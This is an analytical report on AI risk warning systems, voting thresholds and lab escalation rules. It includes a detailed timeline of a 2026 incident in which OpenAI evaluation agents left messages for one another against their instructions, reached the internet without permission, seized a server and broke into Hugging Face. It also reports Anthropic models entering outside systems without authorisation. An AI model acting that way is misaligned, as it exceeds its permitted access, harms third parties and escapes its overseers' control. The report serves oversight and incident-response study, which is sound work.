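# Early warning and consensus assessment in AI risk reporting: should they be separate?

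## What a warning does and what an assessment does

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and agents at a given time, including ones their developers have not yet released. The organisations that monitor it warn, which means telling someone with the power to act that a serious harm may be coming, often on thin evidence. They also assess, which means gathering experts to establish what the evidence shows and where they disagree. Some people want a separate, fast channel for warnings, with one accountable owner, so that warnings do not have to wait for a consensus. Others think a warning carries little weight unless it comes from the people who assess the evidence.

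The dispute sharpened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, writes that the intrusion involved more than 17,000 autonomous actions and that OpenAI took several days to realise its own agents were responsible. In response, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), Anthropic reviewed its recent cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and the UK AI Security Institute also reported possible cases. This was enough evidence for a warning but far too little for a consensus on what the cases meant, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had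 all worked with the same startup, which may have left the test environment connected to the public internet by mistake.

### Two kinds of document

A *warning* is a statement that a serious harm may be coming, made before the evidence has settled so that someone can act in time. Intelligence services have written about warnings for decades. In *(Re)defining Warning*, Proctor (2023) reviewed key documents from that literature and drew out several requirements, including that a warning be explicit and go to a particular person or office with the authority to respond. Cynthia Grabo, an early scholar of the subject, treated it as an axiom that no warning exists until it reaches policymakers and they know they have received one. A worrying paragraph deep inside a long report fails that test even if it later proves right. John Bird, a former US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, said that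 "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment", but a warning that comes too early may reach people who have no options yet and who learn to discount the next one.

A *consensus assessment* is a report, written and reviewed by many experts or agencies, on what the evidence shows and where they agree and disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the main example for frontier AI. A minister can use it to learn, for example, how much researchers know about AI and biological weapons and what the research has not established.

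A warning can come from a *single owner*, one named person or office that may issue it without others' consent and is accountable for it afterwards. The value of a consensus assessment depends on how many people with different views have accepted it, so it cannot come from a single owner.

| | Warning | Consensus assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prompt a decision in time | Give many readers a shared account of the evidence |
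| Reader | A person or office able to act | Governments, researchers, the public |
| Evidence required | Enough to make a serious harm plausible | Evidence that reviewers accept |
| Speed | Fast enough to leave time for a response | Usually a year or more |
| Author | A single owner or a small team | Many experts or agencies |
| Failure | Silence before a real harm, or an alarm about nothing | An account that is wrong, lopsided or out of date |

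The two documents call for different habits of mind. An assessor mostly asks what is likely. In *The Warning Renaissance* (2024), Proctor finds that people who do warning ask what is possible, and go looking for it. A 1992 task force on US intelligence, which Proctor cites, concluded that warning analysts succeeded because they approached problems looking for a threat, which other analysts mostly did not do. Suppose experts put the chance that a new model could carry out a crippling cyberattack at one in twenty. An assessment would be correct to call that unlikely, and a warning based on the same figure could also be correct.

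Warning and assessment also have different measures of success. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, argued that warning should aim to limit damage rather than to predict accurately. By that standard, the obvious failure is a *miss*, a real harm that nobody warned of in time. A *false alarm*, a warning of a harm that was not coming, is a milder failure that uses up money and attention. A warning that leads people to avert a harm is a success, though from outside it can look just like a false alarm. Staff whose managers judge them on accuracy have a reason to keep quiet about unlikely disasters, which is a large part of the case for giving the job of warning to someone else.

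A further difficulty is that warnings are meant to persuade. In most of the literature that Proctor reviews, a warning succeeds only if it convinces someone to take preventive action. Under the US Defense Department's warning handbook, an informed decision to do nothing also counts as success. Either way, the author is pressing for a decision, whereas assessors usually promise to stay out of policy. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in its *Preliminary Report*, describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". A body with such a rule can describe a danger, but it is in an awkward position if its success depends on someone acting on that description.

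### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to judge. A government that acts too early can entrench measures that do not work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious damage. The dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is most limited, which is why the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

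In its July 2026 version, the UN panel writes that policymakers need evidence for their big decisions, but that the chance to decide may have passed before the evidence arrives. The panel leaves out the drawbacks of acting early, while Bengio and colleagues include the drawbacks of both haste and delay. A reader who accepts the panel's wording therefore has a reason to warn sooner than a reader who accepts the wording of Bengio and colleagues.

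A consensus assessment eases the dilemma but does not remove it. Bengio and colleagues state what researchers know as concretely as they can and mark the gaps. They released their assessment in February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and they judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. The Hugging Face intrusion does not refute that judgement, since people contained it. But an official who consulted the assessment in July to understand the intrusion was reading evidence at least seven months old.

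How much evidence a warning needs also depends on the size of the harm and how burdensome the precaution is. A statute is hard to undo, so it needs strong evidence. A government or a lab can reasonably accept weaker evidence for delaying a model's release by two weeks while testers take another look, because the delay makes nothing permanent.

### Who watches frontier AI

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta usually see a signal first because they run their models before anyone else does. Outside evaluators test models and investigate incidents. One of them, the non-profit METR, wrote an account of the Hugging Face intrusion that the UN panel later cited. Governments have their own testing institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at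 the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, draws on more than 100 experts and has appeared about once a year. The UN panel, which the General Assembly established in August 2025, has 40 members and a mandate to document scientific consensus and disagreement.

These bodies share people. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the panel and are also senior advisers to the Report. The UK AI Security Institute tests models, has reported an incident of its own, and provides part of the Report's secretariat. Anyone who proposes to separate warning from assessment has to account for the small pool of experts, who already do several jobs.

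Everyone outside the labs also depends on what the labs disclose. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, called the July intrusion a warning shot and cautioned that policymakers and the public may be seeing only a small part of what happens. Its priorities include better information flows and more capacity at CAISI to evaluate emerging risks. Without information from the labs, a warning office and an assessment panel would both have too little to work with, however governments arranged them.

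### What "separate" can mean

The widest separation is between two institutions, each with its own head and rules. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, recommended something close to this before the UN panel existed. They wanted a UN process with deep involvement from member states, and a separate body, led mainly by independent scientists, to report every year on the risks of advanced AI. Both bodies would write assessments, so neither is a warning channel, but the reasons for separating them also apply to separating warnings from assessments. Requiring peer-reviewed research makes an assessment more rigorous but excludes the newest information, which companies hold. Involving more countries makes it more politically acceptable but slower. Their example of a slow process is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change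 (IPCC), where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and the whole process typically takes five to seven years.

An institution can instead keep a warning desk and a separate assessment team under the same head. Both can work from the same confidential data, and the warning desk has experts nearby to consult. But the head may hesitate to release a warning that contradicts the institution's published view.

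In the lightest form of separation, one staff writes a long report on a fixed schedule and short notes when something happens. The UN panel works this way, with an annual report and "thematic briefs" on developments as they arise.

None of these arrangements determines who may issue a warning. Two separate institutions could each require a committee's approval before issuing any statement, and a single institution could authorize one official to issue a warning immediately. The Chair of the International AI Safety Report resembles a single owner in having ultimate responsibility for its content, but that content is a synthesis of evidence completed after a long review.

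### The main positions

Easterly argues for a separate channel, in which the US government would bring together technical leaders from the frontier labs and senior intelligence and security officials every week to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation for the signals is, and what the government should do now if it were true. Their classified assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the gravest risks to the president. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or statute. The plan is only partly a case of single ownership as defined above, because a group prepares the warning and the accountable person is the one who receives it.

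Others reach a similar conclusion because they distrust consensus. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI. But the workshop's report says that governments with an interest in conservative estimates have been able to pressure the IPCC, and that its outputs have understated the pace of climate change. The report predicts similar pressure over AI, given the commercial and geopolitical stakes, and suggests a role for institutions that collect incident reports and usage data and use them to trigger reviews. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks developers to prepare response plans for dangerous capabilities and to build working relationships with defenders in government and at other companies.

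Easterly's historical evidence is weaker than the proposal itself. The examples are the September 11 attacks, the *Challenger* explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and Fukushima, all disasters that somebody had foreseen. Because the list leaves out warnings that came to nothing, it cannot show how often a weekly council would be right. Easterly describes scattered signs before September 11 that nobody assembled in time, which is a fair account of the missing details about the plot. But Davis, looking at the broader threat, found that policy officials had received and believed a warning from intelligence officers, and that protective measures to match still did not follow, so a faster channel would not have solved that problem.

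The CIA long took the opposite position, that the two jobs belong together. Its doctrine was that "every analyst is a warning analyst" and that sound analysis is the best assurance of good warning. This is attractive for AI safety, which is short of experts, because the people who know a subject best are well placed to notice when something is wrong, and readers already trust them. Proctor gives the idea qualified support, arguing that an organisation does not necessarily need a dedicated warning office if its policies ensure that someone performs each part of the task, and that a trusted briefer may persuade a leader more easily than a lone warning officer with bad news. Proctor also complains that boundaries like the old one between strategic and tactical warning let organisations fight over territory or avoid inconvenient work. A boundary between warning and assessment could have the same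 effect.

But the doctrine has critics, even among those who worked under it. Davis granted that every analyst was "probably" a warning officer if judged by intent rather than effect, but asked for more analysts dedicated to warning about broad, long-range threats. The intelligence scholars Gentry and Gordon, whom Proctor cites, criticise the doctrine outright. When everyone is responsible for warning, each analyst can easily put it off in favour of work that has a deadline.

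A third group would keep the consensus body and have it publish faster. The UN panel tried this on 21 September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, when it released its first thematic brief as an "advance unedited version". The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), presents the incident as evidence that stopping one intrusion does not assure control over more capable agents, but it does not predict a severe loss of control. This approach is attractive because 40 experts from all regions back the warning and nobody has to build or fund a second institution.

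The brief soon drew objections. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why the panel had chosen this incident and argued that it had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle about the model. They held that existing corporate liability already gave sufficient grounds to act. These objections concern the choice of incident and its framing, and a slower brief might have drawn them too. But a brief about a single incident commits the panel to an interpretation while outside experts are still arguing over what happened, whereas an annual report can cover the incident among many others and leave its interpretation open.

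## When a warning is worth issuing

Whether a warning should wait for others to agree depends partly on how often such signals turn out to be real, how often reviewers misjudge them, what a response costs and how much harm it could still prevent. Anyone can put these into numbers, and engineers, weather forecasters and economists worked out most of the arithmetic during the twentieth century.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

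A signal is any observation that might point to a serious harm, such as an AI agent reaching a computer it had no permission to use. The person who examines it either raises an alarm or stays quiet. The result can be a miss, a false alarm, a *hit* (an alarm about a real harm), or silence when there is no real harm. The last is usually the most common outcome, and hardly anyone notices it.

Signal detection theory describes how misses and false alarms trade off. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox set it out in 1954 for electronic signals, and psychologists later applied it to diagnosis of all kinds. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate it with glaucoma, which usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In their example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 30 could come from either.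 A doctor has to pick a *threshold*, the level of evidence at which to act. With a lower threshold, the doctor catches more disease but alarms more healthy people, and only better evidence reduces both errors at once. In the paper's breast cancer example, radiologists who follow up every woman with at least a 5% chance of cancer might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a threshold of 2%, they would find 95 and alarm 50.

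The proportion of alarms that are false also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all signals examined that are real. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for a luggage scanner that would detect 95% of plastic explosives and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. Bombs are so rare that the scanner would have produced five million false alarms for every real one. False alarms can remain common even after a second check. When a company screens employees for HIV, and about 3 in 1,000 carry the virus, someone who tests positive on both the screening and confirmatory tests has only a 13% chance of being infected.

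A low base rate also makes accuracy a poor way to judge someone who issues warnings. *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives the results of Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts in the United States. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times, was right 28 times, and missed 23 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred. Counting the times he correctly forecast no tornado, 96.6% of his forecasts were right. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

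### The cost-loss rule

Finley's warnings may still have been useful, depending on what people could do about them. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L. Without the precaution, the loss occurs with probability p, so the average loss is pL. The precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this cost-loss model to a 1922 paper by Ångström. Glahn (2004) counts papers that Thompson and Brier wrote in the 1950s among the landmarks of forecast evaluation.

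The ratio is often small. Richardson lists published estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Finley's tornado forecasts came true 28% of the time, so they were worth acting on for someone whose precaution cost a tenth of the damage it prevented. Similarly, a one-in-twenty chance of a crippling cyberattack justifies any precaution that costs less than a twentieth of the damage it would prevent.

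Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Each alarm costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, so C/L is 60/600, or 0.1. The boy should shout whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf, even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms could be false. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet, with AI warnings in mind, similarly argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack.

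But people who have responded to false alarms may stop responding to warnings. Roulston and Smith add this to the model by letting the share of people who respond fall as warnings become less reliable. In their simplest version, the best warning threshold for a nearly costless precaution rises from almost zero to about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. The 58% depends on an assumed relationship between reliability and response, and real audiences may tolerate more false alarms.

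Under this rule, the same 10% probability can be too low for a lab to act on and high enough for a government. A lab that delays a release pays most of the cost itself, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people, so the lab's C/L is higher than the public's. Anyone who issues a yes-or-no warning has already made a judgement about costs, even if they haven't written it down. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters publish probabilities and leave the decision to people who know their own costs. An assessment panel could do this without recommending any policy.

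When nobody writes down a threshold, people tend to apply different ones. In the 1970s the US Air Force circulated 149 metal specimens among 17 bases, where 121 technicians used ultrasound to look for cracks. Some technicians flagged almost none of the uncracked specimens and others flagged nearly all of them, which Swets and colleagues attribute to a total lack of control over thresholds. If one person decides when to issue warnings and has no stated threshold, their decisions could be just as unpredictable, and a successor might decide quite differently on the same evidence.

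### What requiring agreement does

The usual argument for consulting more people goes back to a 1785 theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet. When a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

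Frontier AI panels may want to require more than a majority to issue a warning, and the choice of voting rule has a large effect. Suppose three independent reviewers each flag 80% of real signals and 10% of false ones. All three flag a real signal with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, and a false one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A majority rule also counts cases where exactly two reviewers flag the signal, which can happen in three ways. This raises the probability of a warning to 0.512 + 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 89.6%, for a real signal and to 2.8% for a false one.

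| Who must agree | Real signals flagged | False signals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% |

A panel that must be unanimous very rarely issues a false warning, but it misses almost half of the real harms. A majority vote of three reviewers produces fewer false warnings and misses fewer harms than a single reviewer, though it takes three times as much reading and usually more time.

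Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied this trade-off for organisations that approve or reject projects. Requiring more approvals means accepting fewer bad projects but rejecting more good ones. They proved that the best number of required approvals rises as the mix of projects gets worse. For warnings, a worse mix means that a smaller share of signals are real, so a panel that reads every rumour should require more agreement than one that sees only screened signals. Their earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared hierarchies with organisations in which any one unit can approve a project. Organisations of the second kind accept more bad projects, so giving several offices the power to warn risks more false warnings.

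### A worked example

These rules matter most when time is short. The following figures are invented to show how the parts fit together, and don't estimate any actual AI risk. An office receives 1,000 signals, of which 20 are real. A full response costs 40 and avoids a loss of 100 if it comes at once. A *hold*, a reversible precaution such as delaying a release while someone checks the warning, costs 2. Everyone who reviews a signal has the error rates given above.

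An owner working alone flags 16 of the 20 real signals and 98 of the 980 false ones. If each flag triggers the full response, the 114 responses cost 4,560 and avoid losses of 1,600, for a net result of −2,960. Under the cost-loss rule, a full response is worthwhile only if the probability that an alarm is real exceeds 40/100, or 40%, but only 16 of the owner's 114 alarms, or 14%, are real.

A unanimous panel of three is far more selective, flagging on average 10.24 real signals and 0.98 false ones. But it takes 60 days, and in that time the avoidable loss falls from 100 to 25. Responding to its flags costs 448.8 and avoids losses of 256, for a net result of about −193. By then a response costs more than it can save even when the harm is certain, so a panel that accounted for its own delay would recommend doing nothing, for a net result of zero.

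Suppose the owner can trigger only a hold, and the hold keeps the avoidable loss from occurring. The 114 holds cost 228. The panel then reviews only those signals and confirms about 8.19 real ones and 0.10 false ones. Full responses to these cost 331.6 and avoid losses of 819.2. Subtracting the cost of the holds leaves a net gain of about 260.

| Arrangement | Loss avoided | Cost of responses and holds | Net result |
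|---|---|---|---|
| Owner triggers full response | 1,600 | 4,560 | −2,960 |
| Unanimous panel after 60 days | 256 | 448.8 | −192.8 |
| Hold, then unanimous panel | 819.2 | 559.6 | +259.6 |
| Hold, then majority panel | 1,433.6 | 911.2 | +522.4 |

The hold works because it needs much less evidence than the full response. Its price alone suggests a threshold of 2% (2 divided by 100), but a hold prevents harm only if the panel later confirms the warning, and a unanimous panel confirms only about half of the real ones. Allowing for that, a hold pays for itself when the chance of a real harm is above roughly 6.6%. The owner's alarms are above that threshold at 14%, but unscreened signals are below it at 2%, so holding everything would lose money.

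The panel in the example also does better by majority vote than by unanimity, with roughly double the gain. When the owner and two of the three reviewers see a danger and the third does not, the harm is real about 70% of the time, well above the 40% needed for a full response. A unanimity rule would reject those cases. Unanimity would be the right rule for a prompt panel reading all 1,000 signals, because two votes out of three would then leave the chance of a real harm at about 22%. Sah and Stiglitz proved that the panel needs less agreement once the owner has improved the mix of signals.

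### How fragile the result is

The gain of 260 is small compared with the sums that produce it, and fairly modest changes to the assumptions eliminate it. Each row below changes only one assumption. In every row, a unanimous panel follows the hold.

| Assumption | In the example | Gain disappears at about |
|---|---|---|
| Real signals per 1,000 | 20 | 8.8 |
| Cost of each hold | 2 | 4.28 |
| Avoidable loss left when the panel reports | 100 | 68 |
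| Further cost of each of the 98 false alarms | 0 | 2.65 |
| Cost of each reviewer's reading of a signal | 0 | 0.19 |

The base rate is the hardest of these to estimate. Weather services have long records of forecasts and outcomes, but nobody has a comparable record for new kinds of harm from AI. If 9 in every 1,000 signals are real, the hold just about pays for itself, and if 8 are real, it loses money. Even after years of work, an office would struggle to tell these rates apart, particularly if its own responses had prevented some of the harms. Once about 132 in every 1,000 signals are real, the owner does better by triggering the full response immediately than by waiting for a unanimous panel.

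The cost of a hold is easier to estimate but easy to underestimate. A lab might lose little by delaying a release for two weeks. If the panel takes 60 days, the delay lasts about four times as long, and in the example the gain disappears if the cost slightly more than doubles. A hold may also fail to prevent harm, because it doesn't affect copies of the model already running inside the lab or attackers who already have what they need. If the avoidable loss falls to 25 despite the hold, the arrangement nets −355, which is worse than the slow panel alone.

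False alarms can also take up staff time, reduce trust and make a lab less willing to report its next concern. These further losses would cancel the benefit if they reached 2.65 per false alarm, only slightly more than the loss from the hold itself. The case for a separate channel therefore depends heavily on how much trust false alarms destroy.

A faster panel can also make the hold unnecessary. If the avoidable loss falls steadily over the 60 days, a unanimous panel that reports within 24 days does better alone than after a hold, because it avoids the burden of holds and sees the four real harms that the owner missed. But to do better than a hold followed by a majority vote, the unanimous panel alone would have to report within about four days.

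The case for the owner acting alone is stronger when the potential harm is larger. If a prompt response avoids a loss of more than about 512, instead of 100, responding to every flag is better than placing a hold and then requiring a panel to agree unanimously, because such a panel rejects nearly half of the owner's correct warnings. If the panel decides by majority, the loss has to exceed about 2,190 before the owner should act without it.

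The cost-loss rule is less helpful for the very worst harms. Richardson notes that the model assumes people can put a number on each outcome and care only about their average expense over many cases. A society can absorb many small losses that average out, but not a single catastrophe. An enormous L also pushes C/L so close to zero that almost any signal would justify almost any response, and the decision then depends on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well.

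### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The figures for unanimity and majority also hold only if reviewers err independently, which members of expert panels rarely do. People who never speak to each other can still share evidence, methods and training, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such common causes usually make their errors correlated. If the evidence is misleading, adding reviewers makes the group more confident without making it more correct. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels are in this position, since every member judges the same evidence.

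Sources on frontier AI are probably not independent of one another, because most outside experts depend on what the labs disclose. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all used the same startup, so similar incident reports from the three would count for less than three independent observations.

Researchers have measured shared error most precisely in AI models that act as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges, built from five models with two styles of prompt, choose the better of two answers on more than 1,100 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. The formula is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three frontier models from different companies were much more accurate,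 at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Human experts may overlap either less or more than language models do. Hossain and colleagues caution that the formula measures lost information and does not predict how often a vote will be right. Still, these results are a reason not to treat the 0.1% in the example as realistic for any panel whose members have read the same report.

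Overlap between the panel and the owner is more damaging than overlap within the panel. If three reviewers always agree with one another but judge independently of the owner, a hold followed by their verdict still nets +148. If they repeat every one of the owner's judgements, they confirm all 98 false alarms and the result is −3,188, which is the owner's original loss plus the loss from the holds. Most of the gain survives when a shared source misleads the whole panel about 1 in 100 of the owner's false alarms, but none of it survives at 7 in 100.

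Unanimity can be a reason for suspicion. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) modelled witnesses picking a suspect out of a police line-up. Real witnesses make mistakes, so a long run of identical answers starts to suggest that something is wrong with the line-up. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient Jewish rule under which a court that unanimously condemned a defendant had to acquit. *When Consensus Acquits* derives a similar rule for panels that an interested party may have captured. Critics of government influence over the IPCC also worry about this kind of capture.

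Reviewers may also change how they vote when the rule changes. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled jurors who consider when their vote will matter. Under unanimity, a single vote decides the outcome only if everyone else has voted to convict, and a doubtful juror may take that as evidence of guilt and vote to convict too. In their model, this can make it common both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, and a larger jury can convict more innocent people. Sah and Stiglitz treat each reviewer's error rates as fixed. They justify this by comparing reviewers who follow their own evidence with reviewers who vote against it, but jurors in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model can also ignore their evidence.

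The worked example has this weakness. A reviewer on the unanimous panel who sees no danger can reason that a "no" changes the outcome only if the other two have voted "yes". In that case the harm is real 70% of the time, so "yes" is the better vote. Once reviewers think this way, the panel no longer filters out false alarms as well as calculated. Under a majority rule, one vote changes the outcome only when the other two reviewers disagree. The chance of a real harm is then about 70% if the third reviewer sees a danger and 6% if not, so each reviewer does best by reporting what they see.

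Choosing reviewers who are likely to be wrong in different ways helps reduce shared error, even if some of them are weaker. Hossain and colleagues added five less accurate open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models, which raised the panel's information from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90% to 91.5%, while a vote among just the three best frontier models reached 93.3%.

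## How a concern moves up and out of an AI lab

In the previous section's worked example, one person had both the signals and the power to order a hold. In an AI lab, several people share that job. A monitoring tool flags something odd, or an employee notices it, and a responder on duty decides whether it matters. A worried responder *escalates* the concern by passing it to someone with more authority, who decides whether to stop the work. Someone else may then decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. This sequence is the lab's *warning channel*, the fixed route from the person who sees a signal to the person who can act on it. Labs have written down parts of it, but in the Hugging Face incident the concern stalled before it reached the senior people named in the written rules.

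### The written rules

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The decision needs approval from both only when Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

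Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. If the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. When Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and may notify the public. Since February 2026, according to Anthropic's log of policy updates, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

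But a model can do something alarming without anyone breaking a rule. Besides the reporting policy, Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists two routes for staff: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of the company's services, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. An agent that misbehaves during an internal test doesn't clearly fit any of the three. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has pointed out that the reporting policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy, although outside evaluators seem to be able to use it.

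OpenAI divides the job among more people. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company handles incidents. Employees, automated monitors, users, regulators and journalists can all alert the company to a possible incident. Staff then grade its severity, investigate it and work out whether the law requires them to report it. The framework sets no deadlines for telling outsiders beyond those set by law.

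These arrangements changed during 2026, so employees may have had to find out again by autumn whom to tell about a concern. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. In the same month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

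Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, councils such as the company's AGI Safety Council review a response plan when tests suggest that a model is close to a dangerous capability. The company aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it has set no deadline for doing so.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
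|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | Risk assessments; staff reports of breaches | Monitors, staff, users, regulators or the press | Tests that reach an alert threshold |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Corporate councils |
| Who checks the decision | Board and trust, whose approval is sometimes necessary | A board committee | The AGI Safety Council reviews how the framework is working |
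| Clock | 30 days to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model | 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause | None |

Anthropic's 30 days begin only once the company has determined that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models it has already analysed publicly. If Anthropic is slow to reach that conclusion, the 30 days start late. OpenAI's rule applies to its most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which is a hold in the sense of the previous section. OpenAI adopted this rule only after the Hugging Face incident.

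### The Hugging Face incident

The incident grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Many of its tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they left messages on an internal server that supplied them with software, and eventually looked for help on other companies' systems. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

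| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the internal server, the earliest known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices both the messages and the internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the server |
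| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a vulnerability to the maker of the server software |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
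| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start shutting down ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
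| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the message board at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

About 1,200 agents used the July message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. A warning at that stage would have needed to arrive within hours to be of much use.

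### Where the time went

Most of the delay came before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. After that, it told the public within about a day.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team notices odd activity, about 26 May | Break-in begins, 11 July | About 46 days |
| On-call staff let the run continue, 27 June | Break-in begins, 11 July | 14 days |
| Break-in begins, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 8 days |
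| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Staff begin stopping the runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Break-in begins, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | Public disclosure, 21 July | 1 day |
| Public disclosure, 21 July | Full technical report, 26 August | 36 days |

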